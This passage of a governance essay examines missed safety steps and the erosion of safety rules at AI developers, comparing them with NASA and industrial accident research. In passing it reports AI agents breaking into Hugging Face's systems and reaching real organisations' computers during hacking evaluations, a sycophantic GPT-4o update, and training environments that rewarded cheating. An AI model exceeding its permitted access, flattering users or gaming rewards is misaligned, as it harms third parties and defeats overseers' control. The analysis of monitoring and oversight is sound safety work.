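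## What missed safety steps at AI developers show

Until an AI developer runs a trial like that, the best evidence about how its staff treat safety rules comes from missed safety steps that became public. Only a few such cases are well documented, and they involve Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

Supporters of firm rules and supporters of judgement disagree about why people miss these steps. Staff may break a mandatory rule or read an ambiguous one in the way that suits them. The step may have been only advisory, or nobody may have written a rule for the situation. The cause matters because stricter enforcement helps only if people broke an existing rule. One incident can have several causes, so it's better to classify each missed step separately.

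### A test in India without the board's approval

Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that a joint Deployment Safety Board would review powerful new models. In a document for the British government, Microsoft (2023) said that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and that certain capability thresholds triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment".

In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 he had heard that Microsoft did so without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said the company had looked into it further and confirmed Kokotajlo's account, according to an updated copy of the article on The Lowdown Blog (2024).

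The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was treating users strangely. According to Kokotajlo, the board then did nothing to stop a wider release. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's own board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman hadn't mentioned it.

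This looks like a broken mandatory rule. The rule set out when it applied and who was responsible for it, and the people who wanted to run the test couldn't exempt themselves. The term "downstream deployment" seems broad enough to cover a test on the public, although Microsoft could argue that a small trial isn't a release. It is somewhat unclear which body had to approve the test, because the spokesman said a "predecessor" of the board had reviewed GPT-4 before its launch in early 2023.

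Microsoft also told the British government that it had used the review process for GPT-4. That may well have been true of the main launch, but Microsoft did not disclose that it had already tested an early version on the public without approval. There is no mention of a penalty or a change to the rule in any of these accounts.

### Four shortfalls at Anthropic

Anthropic's breaches in 2024 were much smaller, and the company reported them itself. When it replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that October, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's exact requirements.

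In the simplest case, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, the methods testers use to get a model to show its full ability. Anthropic then extended the testing interval from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Under the new interval, they could have finished almost three months later than they did without breaking a rule.

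Anthropic may be right that the extra days produced better tests, but it could have kept the three-month rule and let a named officer grant short extensions in writing. Staff would still have had their three extra days, and any team that wanted three more months would have had to explain why.

Another shortfall, which may have mattered more, was that some tests left out basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers let the model try a task several times and count its best attempt. If a model can complete a dangerous task on 20% of its attempts, making ten independent attempts instead of one raises the chance of seeing it succeed from 20% to about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Anthropic thought it had probably not greatly underestimated its models, and it began to track such omissions.

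The policy also mentioned a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and it admitted that its techniques couldn't do so with confidence. Staff can't follow a rule like that, however strictly the company enforces it. ISMP objected to making bar-code scanning a red rule in hospitals for much the same reason.

The remaining shortfall involved an ambiguous rule. The policy specified some placeholder tasks for testing how well models could work on their own. Anthropic replaced them with tasks it thought were better but didn't update the policy, though one reading of the rule required it to. The new version of the policy removed the ambiguity.

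Anthropic judged that none of the four had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better compliance tracking. Better tracking is easy to justify, but the case for flexibility is weaker because it rests mainly on the late tests, which a waiver could have covered, and the buffer, which was a badly chosen requirement.

### Rules that could be read two ways

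In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would report publicly on the abilities, limits and safety of powerful new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document where developers usually publish this information. Journalists noticed the omission, and Google published a card about three weeks after the release.

Google said the release was experimental and the card would follow when the model became generally available. By that standard, the card wasn't late. But people could already use the model, and a safety report is most useful to them before they start. A clearer rule about when the card was due would have prevented the dispute.

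The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 raised a more serious question of interpretation for OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework required it to halt development of the models involved if they had reached the Critical level. A model can reach that level in hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, both quoted in Fortune (Nolan, 2026), thought the models had probably reached it. But Johnson acknowledged that the wording might require more severe flaws than those in the incident.

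OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the definition. On 25 July, the day the article appeared, the company stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible for the incident, according to its technical report. It therefore did much of what the rule might have required without saying whether the rule applied. Stopping was sensible, but the threshold remained as unclear as the wording at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

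### Warnings that staff could overrule

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how the update got through its checks. Safety tests, which mostly looked for harm by malicious users, could block a launch. Experts also tried out each new model, in what staff called "vibe checks", but their impressions could not block a launch.

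Before this launch, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of the experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, although its published guidance on model behaviour discouraged it. The company gave more weight to the test results and users' responses than to the experts' concerns, and launched the update. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, saw from early use and feedback by the 27th that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on the 28th.

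Nobody seems to have broken a rule. Staff used the discretion the process gave them, and OpenAI later described the result as "the wrong call". Supporters of judgement can fairly point out that the experts' judgement was better than the tests but had too little authority.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was the experts' impressions. This made acting on their warnings closer to mandatory, but left unclear how strong the warnings had to be. If three out of ten testers find the next model slightly odd, the people who want to launch can argue that this isn't enough to block it.

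OpenAI's staff received another warning on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face's systems, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

That decision looks bad in hindsight, but security alerts are less surprising during a test of hacking ability than at other times. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Its accounts of the incident don't quote what the plan required in such a case, so outsiders can't tell whether staff ignored a rule or made a decision that was left to them. If the plan left the decision to them, anyone who wanted to stop the run would have had to justify the lost time based only on a suspicion.

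Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments. By spring 2026, staff were producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April, the company froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating, and let them back into training only after staff had fixed them.

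Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. This is a reasonable compromise because reviewers keep their discretion but must meet a standard when they use it. The stricter criteria won't help much if reviewers still have too many warnings to read.

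### Work that no rule covered

The most serious failures of 2026 happened where the developers' safeguards didn't cover the work. OpenAI had monitored most of its internal coding agents and many of its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In August, it acknowledged that this monitoring had not included every run in which a model used tools. The monitoring wasn't running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

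According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that staff apply only to models they already believe are dangerous can fail when staff make this mistake. A rule requiring monitoring whenever a model used tools would not have depended on anyone's estimate of its abilities. OpenAI's August rules come close to this, although they still apply only to models above a certain level.

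OpenAI also lacked clear rules for passing on a warning. An internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. When a related security incident began on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know its full significance. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether its own data was safe (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI first found evidence that its evaluations were responsible on 20 July, about eight weeks after the team's first observation.

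OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. The restart rule could be particularly useful. In July, evaluations resumed two days after a serious security incident, and someone who had to approve the restart might have asked whether any other team had seen something similar.

Anthropic found a comparable gap in tests run in a partner's environment. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which these tests had reached real organisations' computers because someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic had relied largely on the environment being set up correctly. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

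The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from Congressman Greg Casar to Dario Amodei (Casar, 2026). Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and examined 141,006 runs. A sample could easily have missed all three incidents. If each came from a single run and Anthropic had checked 1% of runs at random, it would have had about a 3% chance of finding any of them.

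Anthropic paused external hacking tests while it wrote practices for partners who test unreleased models with weaker safeguards. Under these practices, partners should confirm before every evaluation that the test machines are properly closed off, tell the model exactly what it may access, and monitor it continuously. Anthropic has asked every partner doing this testing to commit to the practices, but it uses "should" for most of them. The check before each evaluation is much like the imaginary developer's absolute rule about hacking tests.

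Anthropic later added that its audits before release had not revealed the problem. Like OpenAI after the GPT-4o update, it introduced tests specifically for the problem only once it knew what to look for.

Another gap at Anthropic lasted eleven months, from the introduction of its biological weapons classifiers in May 2025 until April 2026. During that time, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

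Anthropic's nonbinding plans in 2024 had allowed weaker safeguards for some partners if the company vetted them carefully. But outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a relatively unskilled person who wanted to make such a weapon. Anthropic later searched the conversations with one of its models, had staff read the most worrying ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

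This lapse is hard to classify. The safeguards were mandatory, so the company arguably broke its own rule for eleven months. But the company hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report, which suggests that nobody had asked whether the rule covered them. The setting in effect waived the safeguards without anyone having authorized a waiver. Because it also stopped the logging, a later check of the company's records wouldn't have revealed the problem.

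### A wider check on promises

These cases can't show how often developers do what they promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied this more systematically for 16 companies, most of which made their promises in 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched the material the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each.

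The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, did worst with 13%. Companies did particularly badly on the commitment to protect model weights, where the average across three indicators was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores measure what companies had published, which may be quite different from what they had done. A company with excellent security would score zero if it kept the details secret, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some companies also do little or no model development, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them.

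The method could also make a company look better than it was. Wang and colleagues didn't use leaks or press reports, so the test in India would not have lowered Microsoft's or OpenAI's score.

The study is more useful as evidence about ambiguous rules. The commitments were often so vague that the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than any then available, but for the companies that signed in September, they covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. A company some way behind the leaders could have released its strongest model yet without triggering the July version.

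Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also suggest that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. Anthropic (2026) maintains a public page about how it meets its voluntary commitments, but readers have to rely on the company's own account.

### Companies that report their lapses

Disclosure also distorts the record of individual cases. Suppose two developers each miss ten safety steps in a year. One searches carefully, finds eight and publishes them all, while the other finds three and publishes one. The first appears to have eight times as many failures, though it is probably the safer one.

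Anthropic accounts for many of the known cases partly for this reason. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable to its disclosure about the contractors, which Anthropic made partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gap. Disclosure can have that effect, since OpenAI's report in July prompted the review in which Anthropic found its three incidents. It also exposes a company to criticism that it would have avoided by keeping quiet. Casar's letter criticised Anthropic at length for withholding its logs and failing to fully answer most of his questions.

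Even a company that wants to be open can report only the problems it has found. After discovering the contractor problem, Anthropic thought it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. It also revised its February assessment of its models' risk upward, from "very low" to "low".

The bias probably affects which kinds of failure become public, as well as how many. Executives will find it easier to admit that no rule covered a case than that staff broke one, especially now that California can penalise a developer for not following its own framework. The breaches of firm rules that Anthropic itself reported in 2024 were minor, while the much more serious breach in India became public through a former employee, and Microsoft at first denied it. Outsiders can also easily spot a missing model card, but usually not a missing internal approval.

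The sample therefore can't show that AI developers rarely break mandatory rules. But enforcing existing rules would not have been enough, because the monitoring gaps at OpenAI and Anthropic were real, whatever else the companies left out. To miss fewer steps, a developer should list every place its models run, including contractors' platforms and partners' test machines, and check which of its rules apply in each.

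| Missed step | Rule at the time | Who found out | What changed | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without approval (2022) | A joint board reviews models before first release or deployment | The board, from reports about Bing; later the public, from a former OpenAI employee | No known change | Broken mandatory rule |
| Anthropic finished tests three days late (2024) | Tests every three months | Anthropic | Interval extended to six months | Broken mandatory rule |
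| Anthropic left out basic elicitation techniques (2024) | The policy's testing requirements | Anthropic | It tracks such omissions | Broken mandatory rule |
| Anthropic did not establish a safety buffer in one area (2024) | A sixfold margin | Anthropic | The new policy acknowledges the difficulty | Broken mandatory rule that staff couldn't meet |
| Anthropic changed test tasks without updating its policy (2024) | Unclear whether an update was necessary | Anthropic | Clearer wording | Ambiguous rule |
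| Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card late (2025) | Public reports on powerful new models | Journalists | Google published the card | Ambiguous rule |
| OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite testers' concerns (2025) | Testers' impressions could not block a launch | Users and OpenAI | Behaviour problems can block a launch | Advisory step |
| OpenAI let an evaluation continue after an alert (June 2026) | Apparently left to on-call staff | OpenAI, in its later investigation | Clearer rules on escalating and stopping | Advisory step, as far as outsiders can tell |
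| Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings (2026) | Reviewers judged each warning | Anthropic | Stricter criteria for dismissal | Advisory step |
| OpenAI did not monitor the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident (July 2026) | Monitoring focused on other work | Hugging Face detected the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its own evaluations | Monitoring required for more work | No rule covered it |
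| Anthropic did not fully monitor partners' tests (2026) | Apparently no common requirements for partners | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Partners asked to commit to set practices | No rule covered it |
| Anthropic's classifiers did not run on contractors' chats (2025–26) | Classifiers required, but nobody had considered these platforms | Anthropic disclosed it | Gap closed; earlier risk rating raised | No rule clearly covered it, or staff broke one unknowingly |

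## What weakens the distinction over time

A mandatory rule may not last, even if it covers the right work and staff follow it carefully while it is new. People gradually find easier ways of working, and managers add new rules until nobody can follow them all. The company may also rewrite the rule or reassign the staff responsible for it.

### Pressure towards the edge

Drift is the gradual movement of everyday practice away from the written rule. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained it by picturing work as movement inside a space with three edges, beyond which lie financial failure, an unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from financial failure by demanding efficiency, while workers look for methods that take less effort. Both pressures move the work towards the edge where accidents happen.

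Work can become less safe without anyone deciding that it should. People vary how they do a job from day to day, so they have plenty of chances to discover shortcuts. They notice the time saved at once, but usually can't see how much of the safety margin they have used up.

Extra layers of protection can hide the problem, because someone can weaken one defence without any visible effect while the others still work. Rasmussen therefore expected such defences to degenerate steadily wherever the pressure to cut costs was strongest. His example was a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. The ship was less stable because a shipyard had added equipment that made it heavier, truck companies carried excess loads and managers let too many passengers aboard. Other people had changed the docking procedure and put the crew under time pressure. None of these people or companies could easily see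 what the others had done.

Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months, which shows how long a missing defence can go unnoticed at an AI developer. The cause was a software setting, not drift, but if a team had switched the classifiers off to save time, that could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

Rasmussen based his account partly on court reports from major accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Like IOGP's count of preventable deaths, this evidence leaves out companies that faced similar pressure but never had an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift he predicted. Because the simulation started from his model, it shows that his idea is coherent, but not how often real companies drift this way.

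He was sceptical of two common remedies. If a company widens its safety margin, people tend to use up the extra room; he gave anti-lock brakes as an example. Safety campaigns help only as long as managers keep them going. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near it. He thought this could be safer than demanding a very large margin, which would wear away unpredictably.

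An AI developer could show every research team how many of its runs lack monitoring and how old its latest test results are. Teams would then see early on when their safety practices were slipping. Showing them how much slipping is safe is much harder, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be before a gap in monitoring becomes dangerous.

### How exceptions became normal at NASA

Experienced engineers can watch a warning sign for years without stopping work, and commercial pressure doesn't fully explain why. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this question after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had also damaged the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the engineers' repairs, which included a heat-resistant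 putty. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains how engineers came to discount the warnings. When a flight with little or no damage followed one with damage, it suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some damage occurred in such unusual conditions that engineers didn't expect to see it again. Eventually damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign the shuttle was working as predicted. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

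A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38% (0.96²⁴). An AI developer that has released ten models without serious harm has even less reason to be confident, particularly if each model is more capable than the last.

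NASA's staff generally followed the rules. Vaughan writes that they believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed them all. Before each launch, a four-level review gave specialists a chance to challenge the engineers' conclusions, but the reviewers depended on analysis from the same project teams that had already accepted the damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that NASA's problem-tracking system let flights continue with no record of waivers or launch constraints.

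The NASA case is worse for supporters of mandatory rules than simple disobedience would be, because an auditor who checked only whether NASA had held its reviews would have found little wrong.

AI developers have made individual decisions that could start the same kind of drift. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments, and OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking evaluation continue after an alert. A mistaken decision becomes drift only if the next reviewer treats it as a precedent, and the public accounts don't show whether anyone did.

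A waiver that expires with each model would help. The team would have to ask again for the next model, and the officer would see how many times the company had already accepted the same problem, which would make it harder to call another exception a special case.

### Two groups that drift apart

Groups that work together can also drift in different directions. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, examines a 1994 case in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The attack killed 26 peacekeepers, according to ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*.

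Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the accident partly to what he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Drift is especially dangerous where two groups depend on each other, because each knows its own shortcuts but may assume that the other still follows the written procedure.

AI developers depend on outsiders when a partner runs their tests. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic had relied on a partner's environment being closed to the internet, but the environment was connected. Nobody has shown that the partner's practice had drifted from an earlier standard, since there was apparently no common standard. Either way, someone should test the connection before each evaluation, because a document describing the environment can be out of date.

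### Too many rules

A company that discovers drift will often write another rule. Over the years this can produce what researchers call safety clutter: procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. Some clutter is duplication, such as two departments asking for the same form. Some comes from applying a precaution for one dangerous job to many harmless ones. Managers can also create clutter by specifying a task in far more detail than it needs.

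Adding a rule is much easier than removing one. A manager looks responsible for adding a check after an accident, but may be blamed for the next accident after removing one, even if the check was useless. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that construction companies often responded to serious incidents with blanket requirements, which also applied to work where the danger didn't exist. One safety coordinator said of an outdated policy, "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now."

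Hospital staff have similar complaints. Halligan, Janes and Conner (2023), in *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value*, surveyed healthcare workers in Britain and Australia, who frequently named paperwork, duplication and intentional rounding (nurses visiting patients at set times) as low-value safety practices. The survey was exploratory and measured opinions. A practice that irritates nurses may still protect patients, so a hospital should test it before dropping it.

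Having too many mandatory rules weakens them, because staff have to choose which ones to follow. Suppose an AI developer requires 60 steps before a release, and they take an average of 20 minutes each, or 20 hours in total. A team with only ten hours has to skip some, and will probably do the steps that are quick or that someone will check. The team is then treating the whole list as guidance, even though every step is still mandatory on paper.

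There is no good public evidence of how cluttered AI developers' internal policies are. OpenAI would be a sensible place to look, because it has added many requirements since the Hugging Face incident, including an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. If a small, routine job needs the same document as a major training run, researchers will soon learn to copy the previous safety case.

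One remedy is to give each new rule an expiry date, so that someone has to defend keeping it. An industry can also shorten an existing list, as IOGP did with its Life-Saving Rules. But IOGP could use ten years of fatality data to see which rules mattered. An AI developer has much less evidence, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it removed a rule because it was useless or because it was inconvenient.

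### Narrowing a standard as it comes into force

Some revision is necessary when technology changes quickly. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, which was too slow for many industries. Companies can revise their own policies in days, which lets them correct bad rules quickly but also loosen good ones as soon as those rules conflict with their interests.

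Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard on 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The standard sets out whom the company must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, willingly or not. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who planned to steal the weights for money.

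Anthropic activated ASL-3 in the same month, so it reduced the standard's requirements at about the time it had to start meeting them. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it concerned theft by employees, which is one of the main ways a company could lose its model weights.

The amendment has an innocent explanation. Karnofsky later recalled that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated employees with authorised access, and the amendment settled the question. A company that can't meet one reading of an ambiguous rule should say so before claiming to comply. But Anthropic chose the easier reading, and it could have settled the question months earlier, when less depended on the answer.

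Anthropic at least announced the change and recorded it in a changelog. Rost objects that no outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences. California's SB 53 now requires a published justification for any material change to a framework, but it doesn't give anyone the right to veto the change.

Other companies have explained less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In February, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the testing commitment and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. The study found no clear justification for the changes. It adds that a company's practice may have stayed the same or even improved, but outsiders can't tell without a record of the reasons.

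### Permission to match a careless rival

Several frameworks have a clause that lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. In the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, the clause was a footnote about an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example, in which "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it.

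The second version set a much lower bar. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. That developer didn't have to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe, so a clause written as a precaution against disaster could now apply to ordinary competition. Anthropic said it would also invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate the danger.

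OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a similar clause that April, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

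These conditions make OpenAI's clause firmer than the one in Anthropic's second version. The public acknowledgement is especially useful because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has made it. But OpenAI makes the other judgements itself, and would do so just after a rival had released a powerful product.

Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when rivals have weaker ones could lower standards across an industry. In a hypothetical case, three developers have safeguards that an expert would score at 9, 7 and 3 out of 10. The first cites the third's weaker safeguards and lowers its own to 5. The second now has two rivals with weaker safeguards, so it also drops to 5. The average has fallen from 6.3 to 4.3, although the third developer has changed nothing. A promise to stay more protective than the weakest rival would stop the fall somewhere above 3, but if that rival got worse,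 the others could follow.

Google DeepMind added a related provision in the third version of its framework, which lets it consider in deployment decisions how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. That is a fair point about competition, but it doesn't explain why the company itself should decide when the exception applies.

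Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards. Since rewriting its policy in 2026, Anthropic has promised a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. A legal minimum for every developer would be a stronger remedy, because a company could then cite the law when investors asked why it hadn't copied a careless rival.

### When nobody can rule a threshold out

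A rule can also weaken without any change in wording as models approach its threshold. When a model is far below the threshold, even a crude test can show that it hasn't crossed it. Closer to the threshold, the same test is inconclusive, and whether the rule applies depends on who has the burden of proof.

Suppose a dangerous ability starts at a score of 100, and the test has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 10 points. A model that scores 60 is almost certainly below that threshold. With no other evidence, a model that scores 90 has about a 16% chance of being above it. If the developer must apply safeguards unless it is 95% confident that the model is below 100, they start at a score of about 84. If it must apply them only once it is 95% confident that the model is above 100, they start at about 116. If models improve by ten points each generation, the second rule could delay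 the safeguards by three generations.

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher who works remotely. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

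When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report on the next model, Opus 4.6, along with its decision. This was a good solution because people can agree that a new model is better than an old one more easily than they can agree on whether it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic did the extra work without having to settle the second question.

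Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy dropped AI R&D-4, so the company's obligations no longer depended on the difficult question about junior researchers. The new threshold for automated research was based on the next level up in the old policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for a year, so the rewrite was not simply a reaction to Opus 4.6. Even so, a company that replaces a threshold just as it becomes unclear whether its models have crossed it will struggle to persuade outsiders that the timing didn't matter.

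A developer could avoid the problem by deciding in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. Karnofsky's buffer does this, but the early safeguards can't be too burdensome, or staff will be under pressure to conclude that the model isn't near the threshold yet.

### A rule without its team

A reorganisation can weaken a rule if nobody clearly takes over the work it requires. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which summarises the report, senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for areas such as biology and hacking.

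OpenAI denies the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, adding that leaders in each area report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The two sides seem to agree on who does the work but not on whether those people still form a team.

Distributing the work could improve safety. Specialists who sit with the engineers hear about problems earlier, and a central team can become a place where people send warnings and then forget them. But specialists inside a product group may depend on its managers for information, staff and promotion. NASA's safety staff similarly got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking, and could not independently test its engineers' conclusions.

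OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in early August, after the reported change, which shows that someone there could still act on a dangerous result. TNW points out that the company hasn't said who made that decision. OpenAI could protect its rules from the next reorganisation by stating in its framework which job is responsible for each rule and publicly announcing any transfer of that responsibility.

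### Rules that tighten after an incident

Rules can also become stricter over time. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its rules on isolation and monitoring. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators. By November, OpenAI had turned its September advice on safety documentation into a requirement.

NASA tightened its rules after Challenger too. It reviewed every item on its list of critical parts, began recording all anomalies and let engineers take part in every level of the launch review. Astronauts joined management and signed the final launch authorisation. NASA also promised to put safety ahead of the schedule.

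One recommendation would have given a new headquarters safety office direct authority over all NASA safety staff. NASA set up the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and got its money from the activities it was supposed to check. Other improvements disappeared over time. Vaughan thinks fading attention may have played a part, but she also blames budget and policy decisions by the White House and Congress. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost Columbia in an accident with very similar organisational causes.

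NASA's experience suggests that a company should use the period after an incident to change who has money and authority, because new procedures are easier to abandon. OpenAI's stop control will be hard to remove now that the company's inference engines depend on it, but its promise to consult more widely about alerts would be much easier to forget. The first serious test will probably come when a launch is late and memories of the summer of 2026 have faded.

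### Telling a revision from erosion

A company can loosen a rule for good reasons or tighten one for bad reasons. Outsiders can't know executives' motives, but they can examine how the company made the change.

The timing of a revision is often the best sign of why a company made it. A company that revises a rule before it knows how much the rule will restrict it is more likely to be thinking about safety. It also matters whether the company tightens or loosens its rules, especially over several revisions. A company that learns from experience should make some rules stricter and others looser. If it mostly loosens rules when they start to restrict it, its explanations deserve less trust. As a small example, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after staff had missed the shorter one.

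| Change | Timing | Direction | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds a clause about competitors (April 2025) | It named no rival that had triggered the clause | Looser, with conditions | Published with the change |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard (May 2025) | The month it activated the standard | Looser | A short notice and a changelog |
| xAI replaces firm promises with "may" (August 2025) | Six months after the previous version | Looser | No clear justification |
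| Anthropic drops AI R&D-4 (February 2026) | Two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out | Looser | Long explanation of the whole rewrite |
| OpenAI requires more isolation and monitoring (August 2026) | Weeks after a serious incident | Tighter | Published with the new rules |

Who approves a change also matters. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy. This is better than leaving the decision to the team that wants to train the next model, but the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Approval by someone with no stake in the launch would be more convincing.

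An explanation is most useful if the company publishes it before the change takes effect. Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite at unusual length, but only when it released the new policy, which was too late for critics to influence the decision. A month's notice would have let them argue about the text while Anthropic could still change it. Urgent fixes to a dangerous rule could take effect immediately, with the explanation published afterward.

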